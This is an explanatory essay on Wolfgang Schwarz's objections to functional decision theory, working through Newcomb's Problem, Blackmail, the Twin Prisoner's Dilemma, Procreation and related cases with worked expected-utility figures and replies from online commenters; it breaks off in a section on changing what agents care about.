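# Wolfgang Schwarz on whether functional decision theory's agents do better

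## The claim that FDT agents get more utility

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented in a 2017 paper. They offered it as a rival to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two theories that philosophers have mostly argued over since the 1970s. They argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it get more of what they want than agents who follow CDT or EDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts this, and doubts that it would settle which theory is right even if it were true.

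Schwarz came to the theory when a philosophy journal asked him to referee the paper. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the manuscript because it had already gone through one round of revision and still had serious problems. He then published much of his report in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he also explained why he thinks the theory is wrong.

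Schwarz finds most published arguments unconvincing, so he thinks that finding a paper unconvincing is not in itself a reason for a referee to reject it. He complained to the journal about the paper's execution, saying that it did not explain how to work out probabilities on the suppositions that FDT requires, that it overlooked similar earlier theories by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, and that its criticisms of CDT and EDT contained mistakes. He thought that a few more rounds of work could have made it publishable. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a companion paper that defends the same theory, did pass peer review and appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*. According to MIRI's *New paper*, it grew out of material cut from early drafts of the longer paper.

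### How the three theories evaluate an act

All three theories direct an agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option A, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(A) = P_A(o₁) × U(o₁) + P_A(o₂) × U(o₂) + …

The dispute is about the subscript. P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o given option A, and the theories differ over what "given" means.

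In CDT, the probability of an outcome depends on what the act would cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. The agent holds fixed whatever the act cannot affect, including everything that has already happened.

In EDT, the probability is the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given the act, whether or not the act would cause that outcome. The agent therefore chooses the act she would most like to learn she was performing. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts this in EDT's favour, at least at first glance, because followers of CDT must say that a rational agent sometimes chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one.

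An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function. For each act A, she asks what would happen if the function's output were A, supposing that everything else that computes the same function would also output A. Two calculators, for example, show the same answer to the same sum, though neither causes the other's display. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes causal dependence but not mere correlation. If a predictor forecasts an agent's choice by using the same reasoning as the agent, the forecast depends subjunctively on the agent's decision function, even if the predictor made it the day before.

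The supposition is odd because a function's output is a mathematical fact, so it is impossible for it to have been different. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory general account of reasoning from impossible suppositions, and they treat this as the theory's main open problem.

### Four dilemmas

In **Newcomb's Problem** an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take just the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times out of 100, and the agent knows this and cares only about money.

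An FDT agent reasons that the forecast depends on the same function as her choice. If the function's output is one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. If the output is two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01. So she compares:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. An EDT agent calculates the same two figures, but does so because her one-boxing would be strong evidence that the box is full.

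A CDT agent cannot affect what is already in the box. Let p be her probability that it is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty. Over many trials, CDT agents average $11,000 and FDT agents $990,000.

With these prizes, one-boxers do better on average if the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate, provided she is equally accurate about both kinds of agent.

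**Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes** differs only in that the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. CDT again recommends taking both, because doing so gets her an extra $1,000. EDT now recommends this too, as Schwarz notes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. Once the agent has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. If her decision function told her to take both boxes when she saw that both were full, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left one of them empty.

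The exact rule for filling the box matters here. In Schwarz's statement, the predictor fills it if she has predicted that the participant will one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares specify that she fills it only if she predicts that the agent would one-box *on seeing both boxes full*. Under that rule, an FDT agent who finds the box empty takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on what the agent does on seeing an empty box.

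In Schwarz's version of **Blackmail**, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and he refuses and exposes her, his secret also comes out and both suffer. He would be better off paying. Stormy can predict Donald's reaction extremely reliably, though not perfectly, and she benefits from blackmailing him only if he would pay. Donald is certain he will never be in such a position again, so refusing would not earn him a useful reputation.

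Once the demand has arrived, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, while FDT recommends refusing. An FDT agent compares a world where her decision function yields payment, and Stormy therefore blackmails her, with one where it yields refusal and Stormy probably leaves her alone.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin has no predictor. The police have arrested Twinky and her clone, and each must choose whether to confess without knowing what the other does. Neither cares what happens to the other. Each gets five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years.

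CDT recommends confessing, which reduces Twinky's sentence from one year to none if her clone stays silent, and from ten years to five if the clone confesses. An EDT agent takes her own choice as evidence of her clone's. Let r be the probability that the two choose alike, whichever option Twinky chooses. Silence then means r + 10(1 − r) years on average, and confession means 5r years. Silence is better whenever r exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and for a clone r should be well above that. FDT recommends silence too, because both prisoners are computing the same function and so will get either one year each or five years each.

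| Dilemma | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's Problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Newcomb's Problem, transparent boxes | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box, if both are full |
| Blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin | Confess | Stay silent | Stay silent |

CDT and FDT disagree in all four dilemmas. EDT agrees with FDT when the agent does not know what the predictor or the twin has done, and with CDT when she does.

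### The argument from utility

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In its original form, the taunt favours EDT, whose followers get the million in Newcomb's Problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, replies that this does not vindicate EDT, because its followers' success does not carry over to other problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that EDT fails in other cases too, and the loss is easy to calculate in one that MIRI uses to introduce FDT. An agent has heard a rumour of termites in her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A trustworthy predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house has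 no termites. But her choice does not affect whether there are termites. If the probability of termites is t, an agent disposed to pay loses $1,000 × (1 − t) more on average than an agent disposed to refuse. CDT and FDT agents refuse.

So EDT agents lose money to the letter-writer, CDT agents lose the million in Newcomb's Problem, and FDT agents avoid both losses. Yudkowsky and Soares build what they call the argument from utility on results of this kind. They state it for the version with transparent boxes, and it runs roughly as follows:

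1. A competent predictor can work through each theory's reasoning, so she can tell that CDT and EDT agents will take both boxes and that FDT agents will take one.
2. CDT and EDT agents will therefore almost always find an empty box, and FDT agents a full one.
3. FDT agents therefore get more utility in expectation.
4. Followers of every theory would be pleased to hear that a daughter they love follows FDT, since she will get more of what she wants out of life.
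5. It would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were some other theory, one whose textbooks loving parents had better hide from their children.

The claim that FDT agents get more utility combines a claim about how agents fare with a claim about what makes a decision theory correct. A causal decision theorist can accept that one-boxers tend to leave richer and still deny that they chose well. Schwarz calls it standard lore in the field that irrationality is sometimes rewarded, as when the predictor rewards people for being disposed to make a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, see no good sense in which a way of choosing is irrational if it reliably serves the agent better.

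They offer two further arguments for one-boxing with transparent boxes. First, CDT and EDT agents who had advance notice of the problem would bind themselves to take one box, so it should also be rational to act as if one had done so. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the box, although a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something. But they say both arguments depend on the argument from utility, because self-binding and blindfolds are worth having only if they bring more utility. "Utility has primacy," they write, and their conclusion again describes FDT's better performance as the primary case for it.

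Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge decision theories by how much utility their followers tend to get, partly because they think the usual appeal to dominance fails. Two-boxers traditionally argue that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison already holds the contents fixed while the choice varies, which is how a CDT agent reasons. An FDT agent would let the forecast vary with the choice, and on that comparison one-boxing is better. They conclude that dominance is not a neutral test, because every theory has its own notion of it.

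They claim that FDT agents get more utility only in what they call fair problems, roughly those in which the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except her behaviour in that problem. They concede that no theory could do best in every problem, because a mind reader might give $1,000,000 to exactly those people who would two-box in Newcomb's Problem. They add that they do not know whether FDT is the best possible theory, or what being the best would formally mean.

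### Schwarz's response

In another blog post, Schwarz says he is generally happy with CDT and that two-boxing is clearly the right answer to Newcomb's Problem. He thinks FDT's advice in Blackmail, which is to refuse to pay, is insane. If a single payment of $1 would save Donald from ruin, Schwarz thinks Donald should of course pay, since Stormy has already made her demand and he can no longer avoid it. Schwarz admits that this is not much of an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational, and neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

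Schwarz does not think it is clear that FDT agents do better, a claim that might seem to break the deadlock. He allows that it would be "somewhat interesting" if true. He argues that who does better depends on how one measures success, which situations the agents meet and what they care about. He grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but even that would not persuade him that Donald should refuse to pay the dollar.

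## Two ways of measuring success in the same dilemma

Schwarz points out that there are two ways to judge whether one kind of agent does better than another. One is to compare agents who face the same choice, such as whether to pay a blackmailer who has just made a demand. The other also takes into account how an agent's disposition affects which choices she faces. An agent known to refuse blackmailers will seldom meet one, which counts in her favor only under the second method.

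One could similarly compare two drivers by how well each recovers from a skid, or by how much damage each does in a year, which also depends on how often they skid. The driver who is worse at recovering might still do less damage if they skid less often.

Schwarz describes the broader comparison as the question facing an engineer who wants to build an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime. He thinks it makes sense to count effects on the choices an agent faces, at least if those effects result from her own dispositions. Even then, he doubts that FDT would always win, since someone might set out to punish FDT agents. He also argues from a case he calls Procreation that FDT takes into account effects that do not come from the agent's own disposition.

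Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use something close to the engineer's measure. They use "utility achieved" to mean the utility they would expect an agent to get on average if she faced a dilemma repeatedly. That average includes both the rounds in which the predictor fills the box and those in which the predictor leaves it empty.

### Transparent boxes

Suppose 1,000 CDT agents and 1,000 FDT agents face Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes. The predictor forecasts what each agent would do on seeing both boxes full, which is the rule in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. She is right about 99 per cent of each group, so she makes ten mistakes about each.

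| | CDT agents | FDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| See a full box | 10 agents, $1,001,000 each | 990 agents, $1,000,000 each |
| See an empty box | 990 agents, $1,000 each | 10 agents, $1,000 each |
| Average over all 1,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |

Among the agents who see a full box, the CDT agents each get $1,000 more than the FDT agents. Across all agents, the FDT agents get $979,010 more on average. The two results are consistent because only ten CDT agents ever see a full box, each because the predictor made a mistake.

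Schwarz says CDT agents also do better when the box is empty, but the table shows a tie, because under the paper's rule an FDT agent who sees an empty box takes both boxes.

Suppose that in Schwarz's version the predictor forecasts a single choice, which the participant will make whatever she sees. To be the sort of agent for whom the predictor fills the box, she must be willing to take just the right-hand box even when she can see that it is empty. The ten FDT agents with empty boxes therefore leave with nothing, while CDT agents in the same position leave with $1,000. This lowers the FDT average by only $10, to $990,000. But CDT agents now do better than FDT agents whether the box they see is full or empty, as Schwarz says.

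A reader of Schwarz's blog suggested that in these cases it helps only to be considered irrational by other people, and that the agent should still take both boxes once the predictor has filled them. Schwarz agreed about taking both boxes, but thought it would also be better in one sense for the agent to be irrational, and always to have been so, because the predictor would then very likely have put in the million. The engineer can arrange this in advance, but the agent can't do so once it is facing the boxes.

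### Blackmail for a dollar

The gap between the measures is wider in Blackmail. Suppose that Stormy demands $1, that exposure would harm Donald as much as losing $1,000,000, and that she always blackmails people who would pay. Let *e* be the probability that she wrongly blackmails someone who would refuse. Someone disposed to pay then loses $1, while someone disposed to refuse loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing has the better average, and an FDT agent refuses, only if *e* is below one in a million.

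Suppose that *e* is one in two million, and that there are two million people of each kind. Every payer loses $1. Stormy can expect to blackmail one refuser by mistake, and that person loses $1,000,000, so refusers lose $0.50 on average. The engineer would therefore build refusers. But among the people who have received a demand, each payer has lost $1 and the one refuser has lost $1,000,000. Schwarz has this comparison in mind when he says that CDT agents fare "dramatically better" than FDT agents once they face the choice.

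Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent would refuse in this position, even knowing that the blackmailer had made a mistake. In their example the demand is $1,000 and the threatened damage is $1,000,000, so refusing costs less on average whenever the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than 0.1 per cent of refusers. They consider an error rate of 0.09 per cent, at which the FDT agent refuses because refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. They also say that she would pay at 0.011 per cent, but this must be a misprint, since refusing would then cost only $110. They evidently meant 0.11 per cent, at which refusing costs $1,100.

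Heighn, who defended FDT against Schwarz on the forum LessWrong, worked out a threshold for milder stakes. Heighn counts paying as a loss of 1 and exposure as a loss of 9, and assumes that Stormy is right about payers and refusers with the same probability *p*. Stormy therefore overlooks some payers, so a payer loses *p* on average, while a refuser loses 9 × (1 − *p*). Refusing is better if *p* is above 0.9. With Schwarz's stakes of a dollar against ruin, the same calculation again gives a threshold error rate of almost exactly one in a million, so it makes little difference here whether Stormy overlooks a few payers.

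These thresholds are relevant to a complaint that a commenter called James made on Schwarz's blog in 2022. James thought Schwarz had relied on the intuition that one should pay a trivial sum to avoid a disaster, and had wrongly assumed that FDT conflicts with that intuition whenever the blackmailer is fallible. If the blackmailer sometimes makes demands without regard to how the victim will react, an FDT agent will pay when the demand is small enough, and FDT provides a way to calculate how small. Schwarz granted that FDT may recommend paying the dollar, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but replied that there could still be a highly but not perfectly reliable blackmailer whom an FDT agent would refuse.

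Both are right. Presumably any human blackmailer wrongly targets at least one refuser in a million, so an FDT agent would in practice hand over the dollar. But Schwarz's objection does not depend on the demand being so small. With the paper's figures, an error rate just under one in a thousand is enough for an FDT agent to refuse, and an agent whom the blackmailer has misjudged will then accept a loss of $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000.

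### Whether FDT agents can really lose

FDT's defenders often reply that the cases where FDT agents lose could not happen. One commenter on Schwarz's blog argued in 2019 that if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, anyone who receives a demand can be certain she won't follow FDT, because otherwise the blackmailer would have left her alone. Similarly, no CDT agent can find a million in a transparent box. It would then make no sense to ask how much the FDT agent loses by refusing or how much the CDT agent gains by taking both boxes. Heighn also argued that an FDT agent never ends up in Donald's position.

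If the predictor is perfect, the objection succeeds. All 1,000 FDT agents see a full box and all 1,000 CDT agents see an empty one, so no FDT agent can be compared with a CDT agent in the same position. Schwarz replies that he never assumed perfect predictors. He describes Stormy as extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent can face a demand, and she will then do worse than a CDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot rule out such cases, since they apply FDT to predictors who make mistakes.

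The commenter had anticipated this reply, pointing out that if predictors are fallible, the situations in which FDT agents lose are still less likely than those in which they gain. An engineer would care about that, but it doesn't matter to someone who wants to know which agents do best after receiving a demand, because that comparison leaves out how often demands arrive.

Another defence, from the LessWrong user dxu, is that the person facing the demand may not be real. To forecast Donald's reaction, Stormy has to consider what he would do if she blackmailed him, and this hypothetical Donald could reason exactly as the real one does. According to dxu, whether Donald is real depends on his decision. If he pays, he is almost certainly real, and if he refuses, he is very probably just a possibility that Stormy considered and dismissed. Schwarz answers that he is sure he himself is real, and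 that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He thinks he sees what dxu means, but finds no argument that it is relevant to what one should do. In his view, how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right.

### What Schwarz concedes

Schwarz does not dispute the bottom row of the table. He told the 2019 commenter that purely selfish FDT agents often do better, on average over a population, than purely selfish CDT agents. But he doesn't think this is an adequate test of which decision theory is right. He thinks a "somewhat more adequate test" is to put both kinds of agent through many different decision problems and compare their results, ignoring what led to each problem.

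In the cases above, this test could involve giving every agent a full box, then an empty one, then a blackmailer's demand for a dollar, with the blackmailer reliable enough that FDT recommends refusing. CDT agents would get $1,000 more than FDT agents from the full box and at least as much from the empty one. They would lose $1 to the blackmailer, while FDT agents would refuse and lose $1,000,000. Schwarz concludes that selfish CDT agents generally do better by this standard. But the test does not count FDT agents' main advantage, which is that they receive more full boxes and fewer demands. He admits he cannot prove to a defender of FDT that his test is the better one.

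James preferred a test that leads to the opposite result. He compared decision problems to unit tests, the small checks programmers run on pieces of code. A theory passes if the strategy it recommends for the problem gets the highest score. A strategy says what to do in every situation that might come up, such as seeing a full box or seeing an empty one, so its score is an average like those in the table. James claimed that FDT passes all such tests and other theories don't. Schwarz answered that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

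The Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin is harder to score. An agent who sees a full box or receives a demand knows what the predictor has done, so it is clear which other agents face the same choice, but Twinky doesn't know what her clone will do. Among prisoners whose clones stay silent, those who confess go free and those who stay silent serve a year. Among all prisoners in Twinky's situation, if clones always choose alike, those who confess serve five years and those who stay silent serve one.

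Schwarz acknowledges that people who stay silent fare better in this dilemma, but he still thinks that Twinky should confess and that FDT is wrong to recommend silence. He regards the case as a version of Newcomb's Problem, in which he favors taking both boxes. In his 2018 post he called FDT's advice insane in this case, in Blackmail, and in Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes. In a reply to Heighn he withdrew the word for the Twin case, which he called tricky, but kept it for the other two.

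### Reading FDT as a theory of commitment

Elias Schmied's recent proposal, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, would let both sides keep their preferred measure. He suggests that theories like FDT are about which commitments to make, which is a separate subject from which choices are rational. He imagines a near-perfect predictor who threatens to publish embarrassing information about you unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs the predictor a little, so he makes it only if he expects you to pay. If you could bind yourself beforehand to refuse, you should, and a CDT agent would agree.

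Schmied then argues more generally that, because such commitments are useful and we can't foresee every occasion for them, we should resolve now always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed ourselves to doing. He calls this the great commitment. He argues that anyone who makes it will in practice act as FDT recommends, without having to believe that refusing is the rational choice once the threat has arrived, or that a choice can change the past.

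On this reading, we judge commitments by an engineer's average and acts by comparing agents who face the same choice. A commenter on the post similarly said that FDT is meant to shape which situations you end up in, not necessarily to get the best result out of a given one. The commenter added that someone who ends up in a bad situation anyway should stop following FDT.

Schwarz could accept much of this. He already believes that it is sometimes better to be irrational, and a CDT agent who binds herself to refuse blackmail has made herself usefully irrational.

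FDT's defenders would have to give up more. A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Wei, evidently the decision theorist Wei Dai, does not want to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational before anyone has ruled out a more elegant account of rationality, on which we should do what is rational at all times. Yudkowsky and Soares want such an account too. They say that FDT agents don't need to bind themselves, because they act as they would ideally have committed to act. They also hold that a decision theory that advises its followers to abandon it is not a strong candidate for the correct one.

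The two approaches can also recommend different actions. A CDT agent makes a commitment because of what it will cause, so she has no reason to extend it to forecasts already made. Yudkowsky and Soares note that, under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. If Stormy made her forecast last week, a resolution Donald makes today cannot influence it, so CDT gives him no reason to apply the resolution to her. FDT may still recommend that he refuse her. Schmied thinks this difference matters little for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough.

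Schmied tells Wei that he doesn't think his framing ultimately works, and that he offers it as a way to start with smaller claims on which people might agree. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces the series this post belongs to, he says that the full version of the view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which he goes on to defend. Without them, the two sides can agree that, before Stormy made her forecast, Donald should have committed to refusing, but they still disagree about whether it is rational for him to refuse once she has asked for the dollar.

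## Environments in which FDT agents do worse

Schwarz sees no guarantee that FDT would do better, even by the engineer's measure of success over a lifetime. The engineer would first have to know something about the world the agent will live in.

### Punishing agents for their decision theory

Someone might set out to punish FDT agents by offering them only bad and worse options, while offering CDT agents great ones. Schwarz says an engineer in that world would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

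In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill applies the same thought to the argument about the beloved daughter. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, a loving parent would hope that their daughter followed some other theory. The parent's hopes also depend on what they know. Suppose a long-dead predictor filled the boxes, and the parent knows what is in the opaque one but the daughter doesn't. The parent should then hope that she follows CDT and takes both boxes.

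A commenter on Schwarz's blog replied in 2019 that no decision theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it, so such a punisher can hardly count against FDT. Heighn asked what Schwarz would say if someone punished CDT agents instead. Schwarz answered that this can certainly happen, and does in Newcomb's Problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with a deliberately silly theory that recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a recent defence of FDT, similarly argues that critics who build cases against FDT overlook arguments from symmetry and would never hold another decision theory to this standard.

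Schwarz doesn't count such cases as evidence for CDT. In *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021), he imagines hosting a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal decision theorists eat better, but he says this is obviously no evidence for their theory. His punisher case therefore refutes only the claim that FDT agents do better in every environment. Yudkowsky and Soares don't make that claim, since they set such cases aside as unfair.

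A host can punish FDT agents without knowing which theory each player follows. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game whose host keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses because the copy does whatever she does, while CDT and EDT agents might win.

### Newcomb's Revenge

In 2022 Schwarz proposed Newcomb's Revenge, another case in which the predictor responds only to how people would act. The participant has the same boxes and options as in Newcomb's Problem, but the predictor has tried to work out what the participant would do in the original problem. She put a million in the opaque box if she expected the participant to two-box in the original problem, and left it empty if she expected one-boxing.

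Everyone takes both boxes in Revenge, because the forecast was about what they would do in Newcomb's Problem. If the forecast was right, people who would two-box in Newcomb's Problem leave with $1,001,000, and people who would one-box leave with $1,000. A reader suggested that an FDT agent would want to one-box in Newcomb's Problem and two-box in Revenge. Schwarz agreed that everyone would two-box in Revenge, but an agent who would one-box in Newcomb's Problem finds the opaque box empty.

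*Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* (2019), a post on LessWrong, had already described this case under the name "Inverse Newcomb's Problem". It also added up what each kind of agent gets by facing both problems once, if the predictors are right:

| | Newcomb's Problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers in Newcomb's Problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
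| Two-boxers in Newcomb's Problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

Two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead. More generally, let *q* be the share of an agent's encounters that are Newcomb's Problem, and suppose that the rest are Revenge. The averages per encounter are:

- One-boxers: *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000
- Two-boxers: *q* × $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000

The two are equal when *q* is 1,000,000/1,999,000, so one-boxers do better only if Newcomb's Problem makes up more than about 50.03 per cent of encounters. The figure is almost the same if the predictors are right 99 times out of 100.

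Adding another demon can easily put one-boxers ahead again. A commenter on the 2019 post imagined one who fills the opaque box for people who would one-box in Newcomb's Problem, but then gives them a different problem in which they can safely take both boxes. One-boxers would get $1,001,000 from her and two-boxers $1,000. An agent who met all three demons once would get $2,002,000 as a one-boxer and $1,003,000 as a two-boxer.

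Both Schwarz and the 2019 post assume that an FDT agent would one-box in Newcomb's Problem whatever else she expected to face. Another commenter on the post disputed this, arguing that an FDT agent who understood that she had to do well in the inverse problem would two-box in the regular one. The table supports this for an agent who knows that she will face both. Both predictors forecast the same output of her decision function, so she should compare the totals. Two-boxing has the higher total, $1,002,000, which is also what a CDT agent gets. Revenge costs FDT agents money only if they don't expect it or underestimate how often they will face it.

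Schwarz finds Revenge no more far-fetched than Newcomb's Problem, and says we can't tell which disposition would do better without more information about the world. A commenter replied in April 2023 that we have plenty of information, and cited Soares's claim that problems like Newcomb's are everywhere. People constantly decide whether to give others power over them by judging their character. Someone who is trustworthy gets the large benefit of being trusted, and gives up the smaller one of abusing that trust. Parfit's Hitchhiker, a case in the FDT paper, has the same structure. A driver rescues a man stranded in the desert only if she expects him to pay her once they reach town. The commenter thought people who reward untrustworthiness are rare by comparison.

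Schwarz answered that the claim that Newcomb-like problems are common may depend on simplistic assumptions about utility. He agrees that they might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison. But real people also care about one another, about doing the right thing, about their integrity and reputation, and about punishing those who make unfair offers. A man who would hate to cheat his rescuer gains nothing, by his own standards, by keeping the fare, so CDT recommends paying, as FDT does.

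This is a good reply about most people, but not about purely selfish agents. For them, trust does raise Newcomb-like problems, and Schwarz gives no reason to think they would meet Revenge nearly as often. One-boxers do better overall even if Newcomb-like problems are only slightly more common than Revenge.

### Alice and Fred

Schwarz also argues that FDT agents can do worse even when nobody wants to punish them. An engineer building one agent considers what would follow if *that agent* were disposed to act in a certain way. An FDT agent considers what would follow if FDT *in general* recommended the act, so that everyone who follows FDT would do the same in the same situation. This difference matters if the agent has been affected by what FDT recommends to other people, or by what someone thinks it recommends.

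In 2020 a commenter on Schwarz's blog, whom he calls D, suggested a case in which FDT agents do worse, and Schwarz restated it. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20, which in D's story is his pay for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She can't make him return it, but she convinces him that on Monday she had just read the FDT paper and worked out that, if she gave him $20 and later asked for $9 back, FDT would recommend returning it. This amused her so much that she gave him the $20. Otherwise she would have given him only $10.

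If Fred follows FDT, he reasons that if FDT recommends returning the $9, he got $20 on Monday and ends up with $11, whereas if it recommends keeping the money, he got only $10. He therefore hands over $9, although the whole $20 is in his wallet and Alice can do nothing to him if he refuses.

If Fred follows CDT, he keeps the $20. D stressed that Alice need not know which theory Fred follows. Her generosity on Monday depended on what FDT recommends, so Fred benefits just as much if he ignores that recommendation. He ends up $9 richer than the FDT agent, and this time he also does better by the engineer's measure, because both received $20 on Monday.

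If Alice had predicted Fred's own behaviour instead, she would have given the CDT agent $10, and the FDT agent would have come out ahead with $11. FDT agents lose in the original case because Alice's forecast was about the theory, and a CDT agent can benefit from that forecast without giving anything up. The case therefore doesn't show that FDT agents lose whenever someone makes a forecast.

### Procreation

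Schwarz's own example, Procreation, involves a more serious loss. Someone is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that a child would make her life miserable, but she would much rather have a miserable life than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against procreating, there is a significant probability that she would not exist. FDT therefore recommends procreating, even though nothing she does now can affect whether she exists.

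Schwarz gives no numbers, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct with some. Let a happy, childless life be worth 100 to her, a miserable life 60 and non-existence 0. Let *p* be the probability that she would not exist if FDT recommended against procreating, and suppose that she would certainly exist if it recommended the opposite. The two recommendations are then worth:

- Procreating: 60
- Not procreating: (1 − *p*) × 100

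An FDT agent procreates if *p* is above 0.4. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and gets 100.

The 2019 commenter thought this story could not happen. If the father faced the same choice, his own existence must have depended on *his* father's choice, and so on back through the generations. The line must begin with a man who had no such reason to procreate. He would have stayed childless to avoid a miserable life, so none of his descendants would exist. James, who compared decision problems to unit tests, raised a related objection in 2022. The daughter has a reason to procreate because her existence is at stake, but the story gives her father no such reason. If he faced a different choice from hers, FDT could recommend something different to him.

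Schwarz told the first commenter that he had not meant the two choices to match with certainty, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. He told James that the daughter only has *reason to believe* that her father faced the same choice. He said CDT and EDT can deal with that situation without paradox. He was willing to be corrected about FDT, but only by a proper application of the theory, not by "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement".

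His reply to James also gives a way to stop the regress. The line could begin with a man who had good but misleading evidence that his father had faced the choice and followed FDT. FDT would have recommended that he procreate. His children would then have similar but correct evidence about him.

Another objection is that Procreation gives the two agents different problems. A commenter argued in January 2022 that the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. Heighn likewise complained that the case punishes FDT agents just for following FDT. The blogger omnizoid replied, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, that FDT agents could do better by following CDT and staying childless. Heighn answered, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, that following CDT wasn't an option, because the question was only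 whether to procreate.

That is true of the daughter, but not of an engineer choosing a decision theory for her. The father's theory is already settled, so the engineer can get her 100 by choosing CDT or 60 by choosing FDT.

Heighn also tried to reverse the case by making the father follow CDT. Heighn claimed that FDT agents would then live happily, while CDT agents would not exist. But a father who follows CDT stays childless, whichever theory his daughter would have followed.

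Heighn's other version, Procreation\*, works better. The father follows the same theory as the child. FDT agents procreate and have miserable lives worth 60, while CDT agents are happy if they exist but mostly don't, because their fathers also chose not to procreate. If *p* is again the probability that choosing not to procreate would have prevented the child's existence, CDT agents average (1 − *p*) × 100. FDT does better if *p* is above 0.4.

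Another LessWrong user objected that the person making the decision already exists. Heighn replied that the person's decision procedure may run twice, first in her father and then in her, and that the first run determines whether the second happens.

An engineer designing a whole family whose members will all follow the same theory might therefore prefer FDT. To do so, she would have to count non-existence as a loss to people who never exist, and accept that everyone in the family who does exist will be miserable. An engineer designing only the daughter should still prefer CDT.

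### Changing what the agent cares about

Schwarz's examples are artificial, but he thinks situations with a similar structure arise often and have done so throughout our evolutionary history. Evolution might therefore have favoured agents who refuse blackmail and stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, as FDT recommends. He argues that evolution, or an engineer, could produce the same behaviour by changing what the agent wants, without replacing CDT. He recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for fuller accounts of this idea.

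Suppose that Twinky cares about her clone's prison sentence as much as her own. She now wants to minimise the total number of years that the two of them serve:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

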